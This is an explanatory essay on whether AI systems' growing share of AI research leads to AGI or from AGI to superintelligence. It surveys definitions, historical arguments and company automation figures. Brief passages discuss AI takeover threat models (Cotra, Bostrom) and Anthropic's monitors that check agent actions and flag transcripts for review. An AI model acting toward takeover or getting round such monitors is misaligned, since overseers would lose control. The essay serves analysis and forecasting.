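# Does AI's part in its own development lead to AGI, or from AGI to superintelligence?

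## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and they increasingly use their existing AI systems to do it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier.

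Some people see AI's work on AI as an early stage on the way to AGI. Others think of it mainly as something that happens after AGI, when a machine as good as a human researcher starts building its own successors and the process ends in superintelligence. Both views could be right, or neither. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "leads to" can mean "comes before" or "causes", and some of the people involved believe that AGI is already here.

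### How a new model gets made

Suppose a researcher has the idea that more worked proofs in the training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone then writes code to find the proofs and feed them in, and runs an experiment that trains two small models, one with the extra proofs and one without. The next step is to analyze whether the gain is real, whether it survives in a larger model, and whether anything else got worse. If the result holds up, the team gathers, generates and cleans the data at full scale and starts the training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Throughout the process, somebody has to decide which idea deserves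 scarce computing time, whether to begin the expensive run, and whether the finished model is safe to release.

AI can take part in its own development to different degrees. With assistance, people do the work and AI answers questions or completes lines of code. With automated coding, AI writes and debugs the programs people describe, but people still design the experiments and interpret the results. With automated research, AI designs, runs and interprets experiments and proposes the next ones, while people set priorities and approve large commitments. With full automation, AI does all of the work and human researchers add nothing to its speed or quality.

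The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp, and published scales draw them in different places. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI agents do large parts of a job under close direction, while humans make the decisions and put the parts together. AL4 includes the work that Anthropic describes its model Claude as "leading", which means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision, according to the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale that runs from development that people mostly lead to AI that builds its own successors, according to Live Science's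 *Could AI ever build itself?*.

Pistillo and colleagues split the handover to AI into three parts that a single ladder hides: doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions. They further divide decisions into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse. They find that decision-making has been handed over the least. People at the companies still set the broad direction and approve consequential steps. So a company could hand over almost all of its coding and experiments and remain well short of full automation.

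A large share of the work also doesn't mean a large gain in speed, because a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If coding took half of a project's time and AI reduced that time to zero, the project would finish only twice as fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Acceleration (how much faster AI progresses with AI's work than it would without it) therefore has to be measured separately from the share of code AI writes.

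Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. Humans may still take part. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, for instance if each round of improvements is so much harder to find than the last that the extra help from AI only just keeps progress going.

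Companies use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. The Associated Press found that some apply the term to any contribution AI makes to the next model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, so recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has been under way for years. The fully autonomous kind has not yet begun. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that each model was built by the one before it, but added that the process was not yet fully automated. An announcement that recursive self-improvement is near therefore means little unless readers know which definition the speaker is using.

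### Two definitions of AGI and a bar for ASI

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

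These definitions differ a lot. OpenAI's requires the system to outperform the people who do a given job, most of whom are better at it than the median person. Google DeepMind's requires it only to match the median person. OpenAI's also includes physical work, unless it is read more narrowly, while Google DeepMind's covers only cognitive tasks.

Whether AGI or automated AI research comes first can depend on the definition of AGI. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system could meet Google DeepMind's definition and still be of little use in an AI laboratory. In that case, AGI would come before automated research. Alternatively, a system could automate AI research, which is digital work with many clear measures of success, and still be worse than people at most jobs. Automated research would then come before AGI as OpenAI defines it.

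Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The definition limits the experts' technology because otherwise they could spend the ten years building an ASI and let it solve the problem. Excellence in one field is not enough, so AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, is not an ASI.

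That leaves a wide gap between the ability of one median person and that of an entire research field. A system that matched experts in every area but did not exceed them would fall in between, and Genewein and colleagues give it no separate name. They don't insist on exact thresholds because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Their model is the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. AGI and ASI are regions far apart on such a scale, and several routes could connect them. Recursive improvement is one of the four routes in the report, along with scaling, new AI paradigms and large collectives of AI agents.

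### Four views, and what would make each one true

Each of the four possible answers can be put as a claim that might turn out false.

On the first-step view, AI systems do most AI research before AGI exists, and their work makes AGI arrive earlier. On the bridge view, AGI comes first and its research then produces ASI, which would otherwise come much later or not at all. On the both-stages view, one continuous process contributes before and after any point that people call AGI. On the neither view, the automation of AI research might stall, speed up a line of research that ends short of AGI, or matter less than other causes such as larger computers.

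The first-step and bridge views each make a claim about order and a claim about cause, and one can be true without the other. Suppose AI systems take over nearly all the research at the leading companies, and two years later AGI arrives because new chip factories have made far larger training runs possible. If human researchers with the same chips would have reached AGI at the same time, the first-step view is right about the order but wrong about the cause. A timeline of milestones can't test the causal claim, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI's contribution to the research.

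| Which comes first? | Does AI's research bring AGI forward? | Does AI's research then produce ASI? | View supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely automated research | Yes | No | First-step |
| AGI | No | Yes | Bridge |
| Either | Yes | Yes | Both-stages |
| Either | No | No | Neither |
| Largely automated research | No | Yes | Bridge on cause, against it on order |
| AGI | Yes | No | First-step on cause, against it on order |

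The first-step view includes no claim about ASI. Someone who holds it and also expects AI's research to continue past AGI and produce ASI belongs in the both-stages row. Nothing rules out the last two rows. In the last one, for example, AI assistance and automated coding speed up progress to AGI before research is largely automated, and ASI then comes from something else or never arrives.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

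Does research by a system like GPT-6 Astra count as work before AGI or after it? In September 2026, the month Astra launched, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. On the four-degree scale, this is beyond automated coding and partly into automated research, but clearly short of full automation.

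By OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most paid work, the work falls before AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that awards partial credit. The page gives no human scores for these tests, so the results cannot establish whether Astra outperforms people. Still, 41% on business workflows is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition, and a lot of paid work is physical. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below the position its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations. That ranking compares Astra with other models rather than directly with humans, but it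 is not what one would expect from the model that met OpenAI's definition.

It is less clear whether Astra meets Google DeepMind's definition. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of expert-level mathematics problems far beyond the median person. Genewein and colleagues grant that current models are already superhuman in many respects, but judge them "not yet general enough". They knew of the autumn's results, since they cite OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. So by their judgement, Astra's research also falls before AGI. But there is no agreed list of the tasks that make up "most cognitive tasks", and a reader who weighted the tasks differently could count Astra as AGI.

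If Astra is not AGI, its research work is a candidate for the first-step view, in which AI helps bring about AGI, but if we call Astra AGI, the same work becomes the start of the bridge from AGI to superintelligence. The label doesn't change what the system does or how much difference it makes.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch briefing on 3 September that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Axios, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was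 now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI does not claim AGI in the main text of its launch page.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run AI, posted that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition and no further evidence.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind one of the tests that Astra did best on, calls Astra's results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations,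 and it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes down, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for generative AI, reached a similar verdict on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance but argues that outsiders don't know how robust its new abilities are. He expects it to perform best where answers are easy to verify and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He describes all this as very tentative. He is harsher on Huang, whom he accuses of settling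 a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that critics keep changing the criteria for AGI. It points out that Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force against Marcus but little against ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

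Similar claims continued through the autumn. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg noted in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* that he gave no concrete evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the model surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. On 1 December, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

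These later claims are mostly about how well AI performs at what it does best. Both definitions of AGI are about breadth, so a model that reasons better than the best scientists but misreads ordinary requests could fail either one. Even if Altman is right about the scientists, a machine that outperforms the best individual researchers is a long way from outperforming tens of thousands of them working together for a decade.

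### Cotra's alternative to the word "AGI"

Cotra had grown tired of this argument by the start of 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because the model could not do some useful things people do, such as run a profitable vending machine, and AI agents still lagged humans at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she saw little value in arguing about it, because fairly general and fairly intelligent systems plainly exist, which tempts people to water down the term, and phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different readers.

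Cotra proposes to forecast a self-sufficient AI population instead, meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants, and find substitutes when materials ran short. No current system is anywhere near this. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. She likes this milestone because it exposes a real disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. It also bears on her professional concern, an AI takeover, because AI systems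 that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too.

One objection is that the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. People might go on running a power plant even though AI could run it. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate once the ability exists, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. She thinks disagreement on this point is worth debating. She concedes that there would probably be a period in which humans still did odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knew whether they could be replaced.

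The self-sufficiency milestone is less useful for sorting the four views. A population that could handle every part of its own production and invent new technology would almost certainly have automated AI research already. If AGI meant self-sufficiency, the order that the first-step view predicts would be true almost by definition, but that wouldn't show whether automating AI research caused AGI. ASI might even arrive before the milestone, since a system could meet Google DeepMind's bar for ASI while people still ran the mines and power stations.

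## Did earlier thinkers place self-improvement before or after general intelligence?

Writers discussed machines that design better machines decades before "AGI" became a common term, but they disagreed about how capable a machine must be to start. I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom mostly started the process at or above human ability, which puts them near the bridge view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jeff Clune and Eric Drexler allowed it to start lower, as the first-step view does. These matches are loose, since Good and Chalmers, for instance, have machines surpass human ability before they begin to improve themselves.

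### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is "good enough", people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set a much higher bar: an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

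Good's definition requires broader ability than his argument needs. A machine that designed machines better than people do, but did everything else badly, would set off the same intelligence explosion. Good had other reasons to expect broad ability. He thought the machine would need to be very good at ordinary language so that a human instructor could teach it quickly, and he suspected that language was essential to scientific imagination. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

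B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In reply, Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could also build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". He gave no argument for the factor of two.

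In Good's account, money takes AI past the human level, and self-improvement starts afterwards. Whether he thought self-improvement leads from AGI to ASI depends on how ASI is defined. If ASI means a machine that far surpasses any individual, Good's intelligence explosion begins only after ASI exists. Under Google DeepMind's much higher standard, the explosion could produce ASI.

Good also expected that, before the first ultraintelligent machine, people and machines would perform the best intellectual feats in close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He thought that by about 1980 these feats would encourage large grants for further work. Early AI would therefore help bring about the ultraintelligent machine by attracting funding rather than by designing anything. Good put the chance of building the machine within the twentieth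 century at better than even.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph as an argument with numbered premises, so that a critic could see exactly what there was to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

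1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every premise has an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next system.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will produce the first AI with an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. In his argument, they then extend this method, and the result is AI+. These last two steps follow from his definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on whether the method that first produces AI is extendible, not on AI doing AI research.

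Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that this is true of biological reproduction. It is also true of brain emulation, which copies a brain's workings in software, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If emulation did come first, emulated minds running on fast hardware might help to find an extendible method, and this is the main place in the second premise where human-level AI does any of the research.

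A critic could reject the premise by claiming that humans are already as intelligent as a system can be, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. A more practical objection is to the word "easily", since a learning method might be improvable in principle but need ten times as much computing power for each modest gain. Chalmers's argument can allow for this because it only requires the step to happen within decades.

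Self-improvement proper begins with the third premise. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, which may be human or artificial, by some amount δ. If each system can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough repetitions lead to AI++. This relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 21%.

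Chalmers wrote that, in principle, the recursive path "need not start at the human level", because a much less intelligent system would be enough if it could design its own improvements. He cited Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite their own code when they can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had built one, and Chalmers thought that humans remained the clearest example of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself.

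Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of general intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that ability. This ability must also go together with the abilities people care about, such as reasoning or doing science. A machine could start the process without being generally intelligent if it wrote better programs than any person. Whether the process then led to general intelligence would depend on how closely programming is connected to other abilities, which he treats as an open question.

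### Bostrom's crossover point

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the most detailed early account of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the speed of the process as dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimisation power" (the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality), and R is "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). The design effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than the other two combined.

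Bostrom places AGI first. His takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult. People still do most of the design work for a while, until the system reaches the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its improvement. The process ends in a "strong" superintelligence that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

Bostrom illustrated the effect of the crossover with a calculation. He assumed that people supply constant effort, c, and that the system's recalcitrance, R, or how hard it is to improve, falls as its intelligence, I, rises, with R = 1/I. Before the system contributes anything, dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom chose c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. After the crossover the system adds its own effort, I, which gives dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and intelligence reaches a thousand times its crossover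 level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If recalcitrance instead stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, growth is exponential. Bostrom presented both cases as illustrations and expected physical limits to constrain growth.

At the crossover, the system and the people contribute equally, so total effort is only twice what the people supply. The runaway growth comes from assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling. It also comes from adding the two contributions together, which treats AI effort as a substitute for human effort and leaves out any slow stage that holds up the rest. In modern growth models of the loop, researchers try to replace these assumptions with measured quantities.

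Bostrom suggested several reasons why a machine might become easier to improve at about the human level. Programmers might have been missing one key insight, or a machine newly able to read like a person could absorb the contents of a great library in weeks. The project could also buy more computers and run more copies of the machine. He expected outside effort to rise too. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion from an online reading group on his book, summarises his reasoning that the machine's new abilities would attract interest and investment.

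Some members of the group were unconvinced. One asked in *Superintelligence 6* why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. The same objection applied to hardware, because the project would already have bought more computers if they helped and were cheap. Another participant suggested that a less intelligent machine might be unable to read at all, so the ability would arrive suddenly, but conceded that this only pushed the unexplained jump further back. The objection about reading has since gained support, because developers trained large language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level. The group also complained that Bostrom gave no sense of where the crossover lay, since projects often attract more effort without outproducing the rest of the world.

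Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom also allows an intelligence explosion to begin with a system that is below human level in most respects but has a particular talent for coding and AI research. In his story of an AI takeover, rapid self-improvement begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. By that test, rapid self-improvement depends on skill at AI research, and general intelligence can come later.

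### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Bostrom called such a system a "seed AI", a term he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had once assumed that the process would start at the human level. His 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes, supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems as capable as humans are the designers, the first doubling takes two years. The second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

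A seed AI is a program designed from the outset to understand, modify and improve itself, and it starts below general intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky described early stages in which the program only rewrites its own code without changing what the code does, as an optimising compiler does. Later it learns what parts of its code are for, and eventually it can invent new algorithms. Programmers do most of the work at first and less as the system improves. The process passes through general intelligence on the way to superintelligence, so Yudkowsky placed self-improvement both before and after general intelligence.

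Yudkowsky's own example, Eurisko, is evidence that a system can improve itself without general intelligence, but also that such improvement may stall. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the program around 1980. It could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for modifying rules, but its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms.

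The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project would get far ahead of the rest of the economy. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which works in private on tools that improve one another until it is ready to take over the world. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own work on such tools more productive. Engelbart's tools were very valuable, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else. The comparison is not decisive, because people still did all the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools.

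### Automated design without a general agent

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, treated AI that designs AI as a way to reach general intelligence. His paper *AI-GAs* (2019) contrasts two research programmes. In the manual one, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that someone will eventually combine them. In the other, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, which learns how to produce general AI. The algorithm would have to search for good network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the AIs it produces learn. Clune's main evidence was the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones.

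Clune also pointed to evolution, an unintelligent process that produced human minds. Chalmers had used evolution to argue that human-level AI is possible, but he set it aside as an example of self-improvement because he wanted a more direct kind of creation. An AI-generating algorithm might produce a general intelligence without becoming more capable itself, just as natural selection did. Clune's proposal is therefore the clearest case of the first-step view among these authors, and it does not require recursive self-improvement. He judged the manual and automated routes about equally promising and asked mainly for more investment in the automated one.

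Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, went further and questioned whether anyone would need a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Developing AI is a set of such tasks, including gathering data, choosing architectures and testing results, and developers can automate them one by one. AI systems then improve AI technology without any individual system improving itself. Once the collection includes services that develop new services on demand, it could become comprehensive and eventually superhuman. Drexler accepted that people could build a single general agent but thought it would add little.

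In Drexler's account, whether AGI comes before or after self-improvement depends on what counts as AGI. If it has to be a single agent, it might arrive after superhuman services or never. If a collection of services can count, automated AI development produces AGI along the way. Drexler's subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, suggests the second reading.

Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after large language models had arrived. He thought his abstract account of AI development still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. The account fits only partly, because a single language model can now write code, analyse data and translate, which looks little like a collection of specialised systems. But companies use copies of the same model in many bounded roles, including in AI development, and the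 resulting improvement belongs to the whole laboratory more than to any one copy.

### Aschenbrenner's AI researcher

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treated the point at which AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer as the arrival of AGI. He argued that this could plausibly happen by 2027. He expected companies to then run enormous numbers of these automated researchers, which could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and lead to superintelligence.

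On this definition, AI research can't be largely automated long before AGI exists, because AGI is the system that automates it. But Aschenbrenner's causal account still matches the bridge view. His path to AGI extrapolates three trends: larger computers, more efficient algorithms, and changes that let models use more of their existing ability, such as access to tools. AI's own research labour plays little part until AGI arrives, and then becomes the main source of progress.

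Aschenbrenner stressed that for this to happen, AI has to automate only AI research, not every job. A system could therefore qualify as his AGI while robots remained clumsy and most other occupations still needed people. The same system might still fall short of OpenAI's broader definition of AGI, in which case self-improvement would come before AGI, as the first-step view predicts.

### Where they really disagreed

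Much of the apparent dispute over whether self-improvement comes before or after general intelligence is about what to call the system doing the improving. A system might do AI research better than any person but be mediocre at most other things. Bostrom would call it a seed AI below the human baseline in most respects, and Aschenbrenner would call it AGI. Drexler might describe it as a set of AI development services, and Good would deny that it was ultraintelligent. All of them could agree about what the system does next and still disagree about whether self-improvement comes before general intelligence.

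Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined AGI the same way. Yudkowsky thought a system well below human level could begin improving itself and keep going if the returns were high enough, whereas Chalmers was unsure that any such system existed. This disagreement is about how machines behave, so Eurisko's failure is relevant evidence.

They also disagreed on whether skill at AI research can develop separately from general ability. Good suspected that scientific imagination depends on language, which would make a narrow machine a poor designer. If so, a machine would need much of what people mean by AGI before it could take over AI research. Drexler thought developers could divide the work into bounded tasks and automate each without a general mind. Research could then be largely automated while there were still no general agents, although that would not by itself show that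 such agents came next.

They also differed over what would move AI beyond the human level. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner thought it would increasingly be the AI's own work. Chalmers expected people to improve the method that had produced human-level AI, and Good thought doubling the budget would probably be enough. If Good and Chalmers are right, AI could surpass the most intelligent humans even if it contributed little to the research itself.

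## How much of AI development do AI systems do today?

Drexler expected developers to automate AI research one bounded task at a time. The leading companies have begun to publish figures on how much of it they have automated. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development and did large parts of most of the rest. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what to work on and which results to pursue.

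Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The companies also count different things, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Anthropic counted the lines of production code that it could trace to Claude. This method misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the rest, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. The company's leaders have estimated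 Claude's share at 90% or more, but that figure also covers scripts and experimental code.

Much of the confusion over such numbers comes from differences in what people count. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code, while an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Several articles that autumn said this was already true at Anthropic, but they were probably wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

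Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from an earlier figure of 50%. Companies further from the frontier have reported lower shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune, though that figure is too old to be a good guide to Microsoft today.

AI can write a high share of code without having taken over the same share of people's earlier work, because the total has grown so much. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. The remainder would be smaller than the 2024 total only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. So a lot of Claude's code adds to what people used to write. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together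 cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Writing code is only part of building a model, so Anthropic has also tried to measure the rest. The estimate that Claude leads a quarter of the work comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company went through Slack messages and other internal records and graded its research and development tasks on the AL0 to AL5 scale described earlier, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed.

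People direct Claude closely at AL3 and only supervise it at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. By August 2026, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

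The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how sudden the change was. A task counts towards the 26% only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so if Claude improves steadily at many similar tasks, a lot of them can cross at about the same time. Close to two-thirds of the work was at AL3 in August, so the share that Claude leads could rise quickly again. It could also stay where it is for a while if the remaining tasks are harder to hand over.

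AI also did the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. For example, a model that reads Slack threads could give Claude too much credit for a project if two researchers settled the important questions over lunch and left no record.

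Surveying staff has problems too. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how its employees use its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

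Anthropic's figures also show how much routine checking it has automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, to people. This monitoring is for safety, which is a different task from judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

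### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced the company's automated research intern, which works on well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI supports the announcement mainly with data on how its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. But running time is a poor measure of work done, since an agent might produce a week's analysis in an hour or spend all day on a dead end. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used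 more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

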